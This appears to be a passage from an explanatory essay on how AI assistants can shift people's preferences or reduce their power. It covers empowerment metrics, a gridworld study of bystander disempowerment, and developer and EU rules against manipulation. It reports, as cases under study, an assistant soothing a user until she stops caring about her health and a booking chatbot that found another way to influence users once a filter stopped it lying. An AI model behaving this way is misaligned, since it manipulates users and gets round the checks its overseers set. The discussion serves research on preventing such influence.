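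I(A₀, …, A_{H−1}; S_H | S₀ = s),

where A stands for her actions, S_H for the situation afterwards, and I for the information that one gives about the other.

In the version that recent assistants use, the score depends on what people actually do. If Alice always orders salad, her actions carry no information, so she scores zero even though she could order anything. An assistant that maximised this score could raise it by making her habits less predictable. The original definition avoids this problem by using the pattern of choices that would carry the most information, but it is harder to compute.

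#### Power for one person at another's expense

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different problem. In its example, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms. The manager gains flexibility, but her colleagues find it harder to arrange their own work. This can happen without the assistant intending it, because its objective doesn't include her colleagues' flexibility.

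To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues generated gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a series of goals, and boxes could block their paths. The researchers trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the worlds, depending on the set-up.

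More capable assistants didn't always do more damage, and in the same layouts the result varied greatly with the assistant's objective. This suggests that a better objective could reduce the harm. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes an objective that counts everyone's power. This addresses the omission directly, but designers then have to decide how much of one person's power is worth giving up for another's. The gridworlds may also exaggerate the harm, because the simulated bystanders never adapted, whereas a real colleague would complain about the meeting rooms.

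None of this guarantees that people's wants stay their own. If an assistant soothes Alice until she stops caring about her health, she can still order a salad as easily as before. An objective that measures only what she can do removes the reward for changing her, but it doesn't penalise accidental changes. *Constructive Alignment* therefore proposes that an AI also preserve people's ability to form new beliefs and preferences, especially when it is unsure what they want. The paper doesn't yet offer a way to measure that ability.

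### What developers and regulators do now

Developers' written rules mostly cover how a chatbot may influence people, rather than how much people may change. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows Claude to persuade people with evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion. It forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views. People may rely on Claude, but only in ways they would endorse on reflection.

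OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, forbids a model from steering users towards its own agenda. The ban covers psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selectively emphasising viewpoints. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on users' ties to other people, which says its models should not encourage isolation or emotional dependence.

These rules would stop much of what Bob's recommender does, and they apply even to conversations that designers didn't foresee. They are weaker against Alice's assistant. It aims only to satisfy her, it could soothe her without saying anything false, and it might openly tell her that it was trying to reassure her. By June, she would also endorse her reliance on it, so the test would have to be what she would have thought on reflection in January. Writing a rule also doesn't guarantee that the trained model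 will follow it. If training still rewards satisfaction, the model may learn to influence users in a way that the rule doesn't clearly cover, as the booking chatbot did when a filter stopped it from lying.

European law has a similar focus. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies when someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made, so a regulator has to consider what that person would have done without the influence. That is feasible for a single purchase, but much harder for values that changed over several years. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess.

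Developers now test for some of this before release. Anthropic, for example, tests its models for flattery and in simulated influence campaigns. Such tests measure what a model says or could do, but they don't show whether its users come to want different things after a year of using it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits its influence on users if it behaves differently from one trained the same way in a world where recommendations had no effect on anyone's preferences. Developers could turn this definition into a more direct test by training both versions and comparing their behavior, but only with simulated users, because developers can't hold real users' preferences fixed.
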